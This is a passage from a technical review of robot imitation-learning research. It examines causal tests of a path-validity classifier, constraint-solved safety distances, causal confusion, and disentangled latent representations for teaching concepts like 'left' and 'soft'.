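A row describes what a user type accepts on tables in general, but an operator usually asks about one event, such as "Why did you swing out just now, rather than going straight?" Answering that requires a counterfactual, in which the network evaluates the straight path on the same table without the glass. The researchers could only add objects, not remove them, so they could have answered the question only for a table they had also photographed before the glass was there.

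### How well the network predicts validity

The sentences are of little use if the network often misjudges paths. On tables with unfamiliar objects, its accuracy depended mostly on how many paths per table it had seen in training. Averaged over ten runs with different random selections of the data, its predictions were right 72% of the time with one path per table and 99% with nine. The middle half of the runs lay between 67.3% and 77.5% with one path and between 97.8% and 99.8% with nine. The 99% is how often the network correctly predicted whether a path was valid, although the paper's abstract presents it as the rate at which the method identifies the correct user type.

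The 72% may be no better than always giving the more common answer for each type of user. In the first column of the table, 57% of random paths are invalid for careful users, while 62% are valid for normal users and all are valid for aggressive ones, so this strategy would be right about 73% of the time on random paths. If the test paths had similar proportions, the network learned almost nothing from a single path per table.

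More paths on the same tables may help so much because they separate the effect of the path from that of the table. With one path on each table, a bad label could be due to either, and the classifier could simply memorise which tables go with which label. When nine paths cross the same table and only some are valid, only the paths can account for the difference.

The researchers used ablation to test which parts of the model mattered, training versions with some parts removed. One version lacked the KL term. Another also lacked the reconstruction error, which left an ordinary classifier that learns only from the labels. The full model did best, with the clearest advantage when there were few paths per table, and all the versions approached perfect accuracy as the number of paths grew. Angelov and Ramamoorthy had seen a similar effect with their simulated teacher. With one path per table,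 accuracy was 64.8% with the autoencoder and 60.2% without it, while the full model with all ten paths reached 92.4%.

The generative part of the model mainly reduces the number of demonstrations needed, which helps when a person has to guide the robot arm by hand. Someone willing to demonstrate ten paths on every table could do nearly as well with a plain classifier and could run the same causal tests on it.

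Angelov and colleagues also compared their model with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward a demonstrator seems to be pursuing from demonstrations. Their version assigns a reward r(p, I) to every position p in the picture I, and the best path is the one with the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning needed much more data than their model to reach a good result, perhaps partly because it looks for the best path, whereas the labels only mark which paths are good enough.

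### Repairing an invalid path

The same network can turn a path that the user would reject into one that the user would accept. During training, the computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. To repair a path, it keeps the weights and the picture fixed and works out how a small shift of the control point would affect the validity score:

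θ ← θ + η · ∂C/∂θ

The derivative gives the direction in which validity rises fastest, and η is the length of the step. Because θ has only two coordinates, each step moves the control point a short distance across the table, which bends the curve.

Angelov and colleagues took 30 such steps from each starting path, on the test tables with unfamiliar objects. On one table with a cup and a bowl with cutlery, the careful setting bent the path away from all of them. The normal setting moved the path as far as possible from the cup, regardless of the bowl. The aggressive setting left the path unchanged, so it still ran through objects. The researchers also showed that a PR2, a two-armed research robot, could follow one of the resulting paths directly.

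The repair succeeded in 75% of cases for the careful type, 95% for the normal type and 100% for the aggressive type. The 100% figure is little evidence that the repair works, because the network classifies every path as valid for aggressive users, so there was nothing to repair. The rate may be lower for careful users because they accept fewer paths, and on some tables a curve with a single bend may not be able to avoid everything. The steps can also get stuck deep inside an invalid region, where the score may be close to 0 in every direction and the derivative then gives hardly any guidance.

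An operator can see from the averages that glasses are the problem, and from the repaired path what the arm should have done instead on this particular table. The repaired path does not show why, so the two are most useful together.

### From links to distances

"Look out for glasses" doesn't tell a robot how far away to stay. In 2020, Angelov and colleagues repeated the kitchen experiment's results and added a way of finding the distances. It uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values of unknown numbers that satisfy every condition in a list. They used CP-SAT, from the OR-Tools software package.

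The unknown numbers are distances. T_min is a distance within which the robot must never approach any object. Beyond it, each kind of object k has a zone of influence that is T_k wide. Every point on a path receives a penalty according to where it lies:

| Position of the point | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Within T_min of an object | Infinite |
| Farther out, but within T_min + T_k of object k | Its distance from the object |
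| Anywhere else | 0 |

The penalties along a valid path must total less than a limit, F_max, which represents how much closeness the demonstrator tolerates overall. An invalid path must break this limit. The researchers choose F_max, and the solver searches for distances that give every demonstrated path its correct label.

The middle row of the penalty table is odd because, under the formula as printed, the penalty falls as the robot approaches the object, until it becomes infinite. If T_min is 40 pixels and the zone of influence extends to 140, a point 130 pixels from the object receives a penalty of 130, and a point 50 pixels away receives only 50. A robot planning by this rule would have a reason to stay out of the zone, but once inside it would do better to move towards the object. A penalty that increased with closeness would match the stated purpose better.

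Many distances usually fit the same demonstrations, so the solver runs twice, once to find the largest total distance that fits and once to find the smallest. This gives a range for each distance, which Angelov and colleagues call a safety envelope. A robot could use the upper values when safety matters most and the lower ones when it needs to be quick.

They found that valid examples help to fix the upper end of the range and invalid examples the lower end, and call the first of these results counter-intuitive. One might think that bad examples would teach a robot how far to stay away. A simpler rule with one object and one distance T shows why they don't set the upper limit. Say that a path is valid if it never comes within T of the object. A teacher demonstrates four paths:

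| Path | Closest approach, in pixels | Label | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Valid | T is less than 90 |
| 2 | 60 | Valid | T is less than 60 |
| 3 | 45 | Invalid | T is at least 45 |
| 4 | 30 | Invalid | T is at least 30 |

Here T must be at least 45 and less than 60. A larger T would forbid a valid path, which the teacher allowed, and a smaller T would allow an invalid path, which the teacher rejected. Without the valid paths, T could be as large as the table, since that distance would rule out every invalid path, and without the invalid paths it could be 0.

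Only paths 2 and 3 affected the answer. Another valid path at 100 pixels would not narrow the range, but one at 50 would cut it by two thirds. To teach a distance efficiently, a person should demonstrate paths that are barely acceptable and paths that are barely unacceptable. People trying to give a good example tend to leave plenty of room instead.

The researchers tried their rule on a different task, in which a robot carries a drill across a workbench to another robot's working area. The demonstrations took place in a simulated two-dimensional scene with two distinct objects, and the paths no longer had to be Bézier curves. The solver found these ranges for three participants, in pixels:

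| Participant | T_min | Outer edge of the zone, object 1 | Outer edge of the zone, object 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 to 59 | 37 to 135 | 37 to 159 |
| 2 | 37 to 45 | 38 to 145 | 38 to 145 |
| 3 | 48 to 52 | 49 to 152 | 49 to 152 |

The demonstrations fix T_min to within 4 pixels for the third participant, but the range is almost six times as wide for the first. For the third participant, the robot could report "I stay about 50 pixels from everything". Because the camera looked straight down, the robot could give this distance in centimetres, and the operator could check it with a ruler.

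The outer zones are much less certain than T_min. At the lower end, every zone stops exactly 1 pixel beyond T_min, so the demonstrations are consistent with practically no zone. At the upper end, five of the six zones are exactly 100 pixels wide (for participant 2, for example, 145 is 45 plus 100), and the zone around object 1 for participant 1 is 76 pixels wide. Because 100 is a round number that recurs across participants, it looks like a limit the researchers set for the search rather than a result of the demonstrations.

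Because T_min is the same for all objects, only the outer zones in the rules can show that a person treats one object more cautiously than another. Nearly all of these zones seem to have reached the limits of the search, so the figures give little evidence of whether these participants distinguished between the two objects. The kitchen experiment did show differences between objects, but gave no distances. None of these papers combines the two methods on a single task, but the researchers propose using the causal test to select the objects that matter and the solver to find distances for those objects alone. A motion planner could use the result as a cost map.

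In his doctoral thesis, *Composing diverse policies for long-horizon tasks*, Angelov (2020) plots how the ranges change as the number of valid and invalid examples goes from 0 to 10. The upper bound on the outer edge for object 1 varied between about 140 and 200 pixels, and the lower bound between about 5 and 35. The largest value, 200, would result if T_min and the zone each had a limit of 100, which supports the suspicion about the search.

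Angelov also points out that a person has to write the form of the rule by hand, and that it will fit well only if it resembles the rule in the teacher's head. For example, a teacher might not mind how close the arm comes to a glass as long as it moves slowly. The solver would still return distances if it found any that fitted the labels, and they would describe a preference the teacher doesn't have. He suggests that future systems could search for the form of the rule and its numbers together.

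A later chapter of the thesis offers a way to obtain the informative examples that people tend to leave out. While a person guides the arm, the software compares each movement with what the robot's current policy would have done. If the two agree, another ordinary demonstration would add little, so the robot gently pushes the arm off course. Whether the person pulls it back or lets it drift shows whether the difference matters. The intervention therefore acts directly on the teacher rather than on a surrogate. Angelov tested this on a task where an arm had to visit four parts on a table in order. When he later disturbed the arm's movements, policies trained on these demonstrations brought it closer to the parts, and more consistently, than policies trained without the pushes.

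## Do the links describe the teacher, the model or the world?

Each test in Angelov and colleagues' 2019 paper pastes an object into a picture and measures validity for one user type, so every link runs from an object to validity. In the abstract, they make the broader claim that their method extracts "causal relationships between symbols". A link between symbols would be, for example, that people who put out a bowl also put out a spoon. The tests could not find such a link, because pasting in a bowl has no effect on the cutlery. In the conclusion, they correctly describe the result as a link between the presence of a symbol and the expected validity of a path.

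A more serious flaw is in the printed equations, where Angelov and colleagues define each of the model's four variables (path, scene, user type and validity) as directly caused by the other three. Taken literally, this makes validity a cause of the scene, so rejecting a path could move a glass. The paper's diagram shows the intended order, in which the path, scene and user type determine validity.

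Circular equations can also fail to determine what happens. If A := B and B := A, the equations hold for any value that A and B share. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that a causal model with cycles may generate several distributions. They also prove that cycles among a robot's observations are not a problem if the goal is only to learn how the action depends on those observations. The Edinburgh tests probably avoid the problem for a similar reason, since they use only the equation for validity.

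The paper uses the notation of counterfactuals, in which the noise is adjusted to fit an observed case. But the reported figures are averages over random paths, with and without a pasted object, and such averages describe interventions. An average can hide effects on individual paths. For the normal user type, 62% of paths are valid with or without an added bowl. The bowl may affect no paths, or it may make ten paths in 100 invalid and ten others valid. The researchers could have checked this with almost no extra work by running each path through the network before and after pasting the bowl and counting the changes in both directions. That comparison would have been a true counterfactual about the network.

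### Three claims about one glass

"Glasses make paths invalid" can be a claim about the model, the teacher or the task, and each needs a different experiment:

| Claim | What to change | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier responds to glasses | The picture | The classifier's output |
| The teacher avoids glasses | The real table | The teacher's movements or judgements |
| Glasses matter to the task | The real or simulated table | Whether the task succeeds and anything breaks |

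A link can be true of the teacher, the model or the world without being true of the other two. A teacher may keep away from plastic cups out of habit, even though knocking one over would do no damage. A classifier may respond to the napkin that always lay beside the glass rather than to the glass itself.

An experiment on a surrogate involves no human reactions and no glass that could break, so its result supports only the claim about the classifier. Extending it to the teacher requires assuming that the classifier responds to an altered table as the teacher would. Angelov and colleagues make this assumption openly. They answer the obvious objection by saying that they "cannot logistically perform counterfactuals using the data and humans".

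The experiment's design supports them better than this reply does. Because they had assigned the user types, they knew which of the 12 combinations of user type and object should show an effect. The instructions implied an effect in five combinations and none in seven, and the network matched all 12. Four of these matches are weak evidence, because the network accepts every path for the aggressive type and so could not have shown an effect for any object. The other eight are real evidence, because the network learned from pictures, paths and labels and never received the instructions.

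However, if nobody has noticed a habit, there are no instructions to compare the result with, and the habit may involve something that is not on the list of symbols.

### Causal confusion

A network can predict a teacher's behaviour very well and still learn the wrong causes for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from recordings that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driving well, because the light stays on for as long as the driver brakes. But on the road, the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until somebody brakes. An otherwise identical network trained with the dashboard hidden drives well.

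In a surrogate experiment on the first network, pasting a lit brake light into the picture would make the network brake, and removing the light would make it stop braking. The experiment would correctly show that the light causes the network to brake, but it would be a mistake to conclude the same about the driver, who was braking for pedestrians.

Testing on held-out demonstrations does not reveal the problem, because the light and the braking occur together there too. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment with two networks, only one of which received the car's recent positions. The network that received them predicted held-out driving better but averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for the other. The Edinburgh classifier's 99% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about causes than it seems.

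Still, the Edinburgh classifier is less exposed to this problem than a driving network, because it only classifies paths and its mistakes do not change the pictures it receives next. The researchers also placed the objects at random, which tends to prevent one kind from always appearing with another. But with only 20 training tables, an association can arise by chance. If ten tables have a glass and ten, chosen independently, have a plate, there is about a 9% chance that at least seven tables have both. A classifier trained on such tables might rate a path as less valid when a plate is pasted in, even for a user who only minds glasses. The normal row shows no such effect, so this does not seem to have happened.

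De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that also uses a variational autoencoder. They train one policy to work with any subset of the input coordinates, by hiding a random selection of them during training. With n coordinates there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, each representing a hypothesis about what the expert responds to. Two kinds of experiment can then help to choose among them:

- Expert queries: find the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there.
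- Policy execution: let the candidates act and see which ones earn the highest reward.

Querying the expert tests a claim about the teacher, while executing the policy tests a claim about the task. De Haan and colleagues used as few as 20 expert queries in one experiment on MountainCar, a simple simulation in which a car has to get up a hill. Expert queries did not work on the Atari video games. They think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well, in which case the two tests can give different results in practice.

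The tests were artificial because the researchers had added the misleading variable to simplified environments themselves, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out. In the Atari games, this variable was a number on the screen showing the previous action.

Later work found the problem in more realistic tasks. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay nearby. When they removed the irrelevant cubes, performance fell drastically, although the task was no harder. To address this, they adapted de Haan and colleagues' method to a modern policy. De Haan and colleagues had found that the method worked less well when a coordinate mixed causes with irrelevant factors, but Chen and colleagues argue that, in theory, the method does not require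 these to be separated.

In one case from 2026, more data cannot help even in principle. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a small network that learns to correct a large robot policy. Whenever an operator takes over, the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the large policy's output. If it also receives that output as an input, it can cancel it exactly and has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from scratch. The paper proves that learning the correction is then equivalent to learning the whole behaviour, for any set of training data. The solution is to withhold that input, which the researchers could do because they knew it was the misleading one. Someone looking for a teacher's unstated habits does not know which input to withhold.

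### Pasting objects into pictures

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, show how easily people draw untested causal conclusions from pictures. They reviewed papers that use saliency maps to explain game-playing networks and collected 46 claims about what the networks were doing. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested some claims themselves. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and many people believe that trained networks learn to aim for a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map does light up around the tunnel. But when the researchers moved the wall and its tunnel sideways, the brightness changed with the tunnel's position, which should not happen if the network recognises tunnels as such. In Amidar, a maze game, they altered the score on the screen. Some alterations made the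 network play much worse but barely changed the saliency maps, so a person looking only at the maps would have missed the effect.

Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game and let the game draw the new picture, so every detail was consistent. Saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels instead, which produces pictures the game could never show. Pasting a glass into a photograph falls between the two. It adds a whole object that a person can name, but not the object's shadow or reflection. A pasted plate may also cover a real glass. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it is meant to change one thing but accidentally changes others.

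The Edinburgh results partly answer this worry. For the normal type, pasting in bowls, plates or cutlery changed almost nothing, so a pasted object does not lower validity merely by looking out of place. These three objects serve as a control for the glass. The careful type has no such control, because all four objects lowered validity. This result is expected from the instructions, but it would also occur if this part of the model rejected paths near anything unusual in the picture.

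Angelov and colleagues could only add objects, which also limits the conclusions, because adding an object can miss an effect that removing one would show. If a table already has two glasses and most sensible paths are invalid, a third glass can change little. If the classifier responds only to a glass and a napkin together, pasting a glass onto an empty table has no effect, but removing the glass from a table with both would reveal the rule.

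Another problem is that some of the random paths may run through parts of the table where nobody demonstrated anything. The classifier's output there is a guess, but it counts as much in the average as its output for a path that a person would take. Weighting the paths by how often people choose similar ones would bring the average closer to what the operator cares about.

The researchers describe some of the changes as significant but do not report a statistical test, the spread of the results or the number of paths. With 100 independent paths in each condition, the drop from 62% to 48% would be about twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), which is borderline. With 400, it would be four times the standard error, which is convincing. But the paths are not independent, since many cross the same table. The researchers trained the network on ten random selections of the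 data to measure its accuracy. Repeating the pasting test on all ten versions would have shown whether the effect of glasses depends on the selection.

### Testing what the task needs

Experiments in a simulator can answer questions about the task without involving a teacher. Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning*, present a method called CREST, which finds out which properties of a scene a robot needs to know. For stacking one block on another, it works like this:

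1. Create a random scene in the simulator and find a movement that stacks the blocks in that scene.
2. Change one property, such as the colour or position of one block.
3. Repeat exactly the same movement.
4. If the stacking now fails, record the property as relevant.

The largest scenes had 18 blocks with seven properties each, or 126 in total. CREST found that only five mattered, namely the two horizontal coordinates of each of the two blocks to be stacked and the height of the lower one. The researchers then trained policies that received only these five numbers.

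To see whether this helped, they trained policies on ten-block scenes using half of the possible colours, and tested them on the other half. Without further training, policies with all 70 inputs worked in four of ten runs when the colours were familiar and in none when they were new. The best reduced design worked in all ten runs with familiar colours and in nine with new ones. On a real robot, with ten attempts each, the policy with all inputs stacked the block once and the best reduced policy stacked it six times. A reference policy that had the correct answer built in succeeded every time.

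CREST sometimes includes irrelevant variables. In an artificial problem with known answers, it found every relevant variable. It made no false detections at this stage when movements were exact, but its false-positive rate was between 12% and 23% when movements had random errors. A false positive can occur when a movement fails by chance just after the experimenter has changed an irrelevant property. The method also requires an approximate simulator, a suitable controller and properties that can be changed one at a time.

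For the pepper shaker, CREST's results would depend on how success is defined. If success means only that the pepper ends up beside the salt, CREST may find that glasses are irrelevant. If a broken glass counts as failure, glasses matter, but only when the arm would hit them. A teacher who keeps the arm 20 centimetres from the glasses expresses a preference that neither definition includes. CREST could show an operator that such a wide detour is unnecessary, but not that the teacher wants it.

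### Checks on the classifier

A placebo object would show how much of an effect comes from the pasting itself. For the careful user type, it could be a patch of bare tabletop, cut from elsewhere in the picture and pasted in at the size of a glass. The effect of the glass is then

(change after pasting a glass) − (change after pasting the placebo)

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to text. They change the meaning of a driving model's written reasoning, measure how far the planned route moves, and subtract the movement caused by a rewording that keeps the meaning.

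In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) simulated a robot stacking cubes. They randomly varied the position and height from which the robot dropped the upper cube, as well as the colours of the cubes, which should not affect success. After 20,000 attempts, the learned causal model linked position and height to success, but neither colour. A link from colour would have been a warning that something was wrong.

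Removing objects from pictures has also become practical since 2020. Manalu and colleagues compared three programs that erase an object and fill in the background. Five people rated the edited pictures for realism and for how completely the object was removed. The best program averaged 4.61 out of 5 and could also erase shadows and reflections. The researchers still checked every edit and discarded those that left traces, such as the red glare of a tail light after the car was erased. With such a program, an experimenter could remove a glass from a table in the Edinburgh data and test whether a rejected path becomes valid.

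A mirror test would need no new pictures. Reflecting the table and the path across the diagonal line from the arm's start to its goal leaves both points in place and preserves every distance between the path and the objects. A classifier that has learned "stay clear of glasses" should classify both versions the same way. If it doesn't, it has also learned something about locations.

Experimenters can also specify a causal model before testing. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) does this for robots that pick up one of two objects. Its model specifies how the layout and the requested object determine the target location, and predicts which of the two places the robot will reach for after each intervention. It explicitly leaves out the path, the grasp and the speed. The equations are specific enough for an experiment to show that they are wrong, which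 would be difficult with a model in which everything causes everything else, because it rules out very few results.

### Checks on the teacher

Even a classifier that passes all these tests may differ from the teacher. To find out, someone has to alter real tables and collect new demonstrations. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use experimenters' usual ability to choose how a task begins. Their algorithm hides misleading inputs this way, without questioning the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an input that influences the expert.

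For the pepper shaker, an experimenter could prepare 20 new tables and mark a spot on each one near the shortest route. The teacher would demonstrate the task three times per table, once with a glass on the spot, once with a wooden block of the same size and once with nothing there, in random order. The experimenter would measure how close the arm comes to the spot each time. If the arm stays farther away only when the glass is there, the habit concerns glasses or a property that the block lacks, such as fragility. If the block has the same effect, the teacher avoids obstacles in general. This takes 60 demonstrations, less than a third of the 200 that Angelov and colleagues collected for each user type.

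Their reply about logistics is therefore only partly right. A strict counterfactual about a person is impossible, because nobody can repeat a demonstration in the same state of mind with only the glass removed. But experiments with people can measure averages under intervention, and the papers report averages. The surrogate is still useful for choosing which experiments to run with a teacher. Researchers can use it to search thousands of altered tables for the few where adding a glass changes its output most, or where differently trained versions give different outputs. The teacher then needs to demonstrate only on those tables.

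The experimenter should watch teachers guide the arm as well as ask them to judge paths. People who have never noticed that they avoid glasses may approve a path that passes close to one, but steer around the glass when they guide the arm. Teachers should not know which object is being tested, since knowing could make them more careful.

Eye movements are another source of evidence. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where demonstrators look to discourage a policy from relying on irrelevant parts of the image. A teacher who glances at each glass before turning the arm has probably taken it into account. But people also look at things that do not affect their movements, so a glance is only a reason to test whether the glass affects the movement.

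## Where do the symbols come from, and what do they cost?

Every test so far started from a list of words. Angelov and colleagues could test whether glasses matter because "glass" was on their list and they assumed a detector for glasses was available. The designer can write such a list in advance, the operator can create it by labelling demonstrations, or the system can build it by looking for useful distinctions in the data.

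Symbols listed by a designer have the clearest meaning, because the designer wrote down what each one refers to. But the list can miss things the designer did not foresee, such as the aggressive user's preference for short paths in the kitchen experiment. Fixed rules for building new symbols can also fail. In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a method that builds symbols from measured features using predefined grammar rules, and it produced no effective symbols in any of the three test domains.

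### Can a latent space sort itself into concepts?

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that training cannot, in general, disentangle a latent space on its own. An operator therefore cannot rely on unsupervised training to produce one coordinate for the glass and another for the plate, and then simply name them.

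A small example shows why. Let h be the position of a glass from left to right and b the brightness of the tablecloth, and suppose that the two are independent and follow the same bell curve. Now define

u = (h + b)/√2 and v = (h − b)/√2

These new coordinates are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Raising u alone both moves the glass and brightens the cloth, but a decoder that receives u and v can recover h and b and draw the same pictures equally often. We therefore cannot use the pictures to choose between the two pairs of coordinates.

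The theorem applies to any two or more coordinates whose joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). For any such z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. An unsupervised method is given only the pictures and cannot distinguish z from f(z), so any representation it finds must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two.

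Disentanglement can still work in practice if the method has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and the data have the structure that the bias favours. But it is hard to know whether the data have that structure.

To find out how often it does, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They combined six methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, with six strengths of regularisation, 50 random seeds and seven data sets of simple images. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and differences between runs often outweighed the difference between a good setting and a bad one.

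Calculating these scores requires the true factors, which an operator with unlabelled pictures doesn't have. Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Using the best setting from one data set on another beat or equalled a random choice only 59.3% of the time, even with the same measure of disentanglement. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, also found that the measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

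The data sets were toy-like, and a method with more suitable biases might do better. Still, adjusting β, as Angelov and colleagues did, does not guarantee that any coordinate will represent glasses, so someone has to supply that concept from outside.

### Teaching "left" and "behind"

In *Disentangled Relational Representations for Explaining and Learning from Demonstration* (Hristov, Angelov and colleagues, 2019), the symbols come from an operator, who describes a scene in sentences such as "the yellow cube is left of the blue cube". A parser turns each sentence into labels for that pair of objects. Pairs that the operator doesn't mention stay unlabelled, as do ambiguous ones, such as two cylinders when neither is clearly to the left of the other.

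The model works on two objects at a time, which a segmentation program has already cut out of the image:

1. An encoder compresses each object into eight numbers.
2. For each group of opposites, such as left and right, a small network takes both objects' numbers and puts out a single number.
3. A simple classifier has to predict the label, "left" or "right", from that number alone.

Step 3 gives the coordinate its meaning. "Left" and "right" have to occupy different parts of one coordinate, and "front" and "behind" different parts of another. Training minimises the same weighted sum of three errors as in the kitchen experiment, except that errors on object labels and relation labels replace the classification error.

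The object labels are words for colour, shape and size, which classifiers predict from the eight numbers for each object. The model also learns from the unlabelled pairs through the reconstruction error, since it can reconstruct an object that nobody has labelled.

The researchers generated 6,000 realistic scenes with four objects each, which gives 72,000 ordered pairs, about 40% of them unlabelled. To find out what each part of the training contributed, they switched off the reconstruction error, the object labels or both. All four versions still learned from the relation labels. The test was to work out which object was moving at each moment of a demonstration in which several objects moved in turn. The software compares each relation with its value one step earlier, and asks whether a narrow bell curve (standing still) or a wide one (moving) fits the change better. This table gives the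 share of correct answers:

| Training | Left–right | Front–behind | Below–above | Far–close | Off–on | Out–in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Object labels only | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Reconstruction only | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

These figures measure how accurately the model detects which object is moving at a given time, not how accurately it distinguishes left from right. If two objects take turns moving, always answering "still" is right half of the time, so a score of 0.50 may be no better than a fixed answer. For left and right, reconstruction accounts for most of the gain, and object labels help mainly when reconstruction is also used.

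In the last column, by contrast, adding object labels to reconstruction lowers accuracy from 0.78 to 0.56, the worst result of the four. At least in this case, more supervision did not improve the representation of every concept. These figures are less reliable than the others because about 90% of the pairs had no label for "out" or "in", and only five demonstrations tested each kind of movement. But that doesn't explain why adding words for colour and shape would lower accuracy.

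The software next turns each demonstration into a symbolic plan. For each label, it fits a bell curve to the positions where the label occurs on its coordinate. It then follows the moving object and records a step whenever the object passes from one label's region to another's. If a cube moves from left to right by going behind another cube, the plan would include "behind", although the teacher may not have cared about the route. Hristov and colleagues therefore keep only the steps that occur in all demonstrations of the task. The inferred plans came closer to the true ones with more demonstrations, though some never matched completely because objects hid each other from the camera.

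This filter removes only the accidental details that vary between demonstrations. If a teacher always goes round the back, "behind" stays in the plan, whether the teacher did it out of habit or because the table left no other route. Because the plan describes only what the demonstrations had in common, finding out whether "behind" matters to the teacher would still take an intervention.

The researchers also ran the process in reverse on a PR2 robot. They controlled it remotely to demonstrate three tasks 20 times each: putting a cube on a cup, turning two cups to face each other and placing a cube in a bowl. They labelled only the start and end of each movement, for example as "off" and "on". Given a picture and a requested relation, the model then predicted the gripper's position and orientation. In ten new demonstrations per task, its errors were smallest where precision mattered. It predicted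 position well for "on" and "in". For "facing", it predicted two of the three angles well and position less well. The test did not include grasping, because the robot was already holding the object.

### Teaching "soft"

Left and right are visible in a photograph, but a soft press of a sponge shows up mainly in the forces at the robot's joints. In *Learning from Demonstration with Weakly Supervised Disentanglement*, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2020) asked whether an operator could teach words for such ways of moving with very little labelling.

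The training data are 100 demonstrations in which a person remotely controlled a PR2 to press on a table near a red cube. Each recording has a starting image plus the angles and efforts of seven joints over 240 time steps, which is 3,360 numbers apart from the image. Each demonstration received a single label from one of five pairs: left or right, front or behind, soft or hard, short or long, slow or fast. This imitates a teacher who says "this is how you press softly" and doesn't mention that the press was also slow. Training leaves out the label error for the pairs that weren't labelled.

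The latent space has eight coordinates. Two belong to the pairs for place and three to the pairs for manner, and a classifier must predict each label from its own coordinate. The remaining three are free to hold whatever else the decoder needs to reproduce the movement.

To generate a soft press, the software finds the region of the latent space where "soft" is likely, draws a point from it and decodes the point together with a picture of the table. The researchers drew 1,000 samples per label for each of five new pictures and checked whether the movements fitted the request. For the variational autoencoder, the share that did was:

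| Requested | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 4% | 92% |
| Hard | 95% | 100% |
| Short | 96% | 100% |
| Long | 59% | 90% |
| Slow | 93% | 95% |
| Fast | 52% | 68% |

In the first two rows, the model trained without labels did well on "hard" and badly on "soft" because it pressed hard nearly every time, whatever the request. Averaged over the two, it was right 49.5% of the time, which is what a robot that ignored the request would achieve. The researchers call this partial mode collapse, meaning that the model has lost one of the kinds of behaviour in its data.

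Here the labels gave the model a behaviour that it had lost without them, though one might expect readable coordinates to make behaviour worse. In a second task, pouring into a red or a blue cup, the labels made the model's movements depend more on the camera image. For the same latent code, the labelled model's movements varied more across four cup arrangements than the unlabelled model's did.

But an adversarial autoencoder, which uses a second network to spread its codes evenly over the latent space, scored 98% on "soft" both with and without labels, so the improvement from 4% to 92% with labels is a result about one type of model. The scoring also depends on rules that the researchers wrote after inspecting the data. For example, a press counts as soft if the efforts of two joints stay within set limits. Under the printed rule for length, a press counts as short if it stays near maximum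 effort for more than 50 time steps, which looks like a mistake. The researchers also did not run the samples on the robot, so they did not test whether the "soft" presses were physically soft.

The words come in pairs, so discrete codes, which act like switches, could represent them. Hristov and Ramamoorthy tried a version of the model that mixed continuous and discrete codes. With labels, it did reasonably well on single requests (84% for "soft" and 98% for "hard"), but worse than the continuous models on combinations such as "hard, long and fast". This was because going from slow to fast changed more than one coordinate, so an operator who asks for the same press, only faster, may also get a harder one.

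Their explanation is that the words are discrete labels for continuous ways of moving. A teacher calls both a soft press and a softer one "soft", but a continuous coordinate can represent the difference. When they changed one labelled coordinate at a time, the effects were mostly separate. Changing the coordinates for place moved the arm and barely altered the forces, while changing the coordinate for softness altered the forces at two joints.

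A continuous code suits a choice between two cups less well. As the researchers moved the relevant coordinate from −2 to 2, the generated pour shifted gradually from the red cup to the blue one. At some values in between, the robot would presumably pour onto the table between the cups, just as averaging two routes around a glass leads into the glass. No single type of code fits both "soft" and "red cup", so someone has to choose a type for each concept.

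### What the free coordinates hold

When an operator specifies all five labels for a press, the software still draws the three free coordinates at random. These coordinates affect the movement, but no label describes their effect. In the pouring task, only three of the eight coordinates had labels and five were free. Removing the free coordinates would make the model easier to read, but it would then be unable to reproduce parts of the demonstrations.

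The labelled coordinates, too, may carry information that their labels don't describe. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an image and then use those concepts to make a decision. For example, a model might identify a bird's species from "black wings" and "medium-sized". The design is meant to guarantee that the named concepts explain the decision, but their predicted values can leak other information into it.

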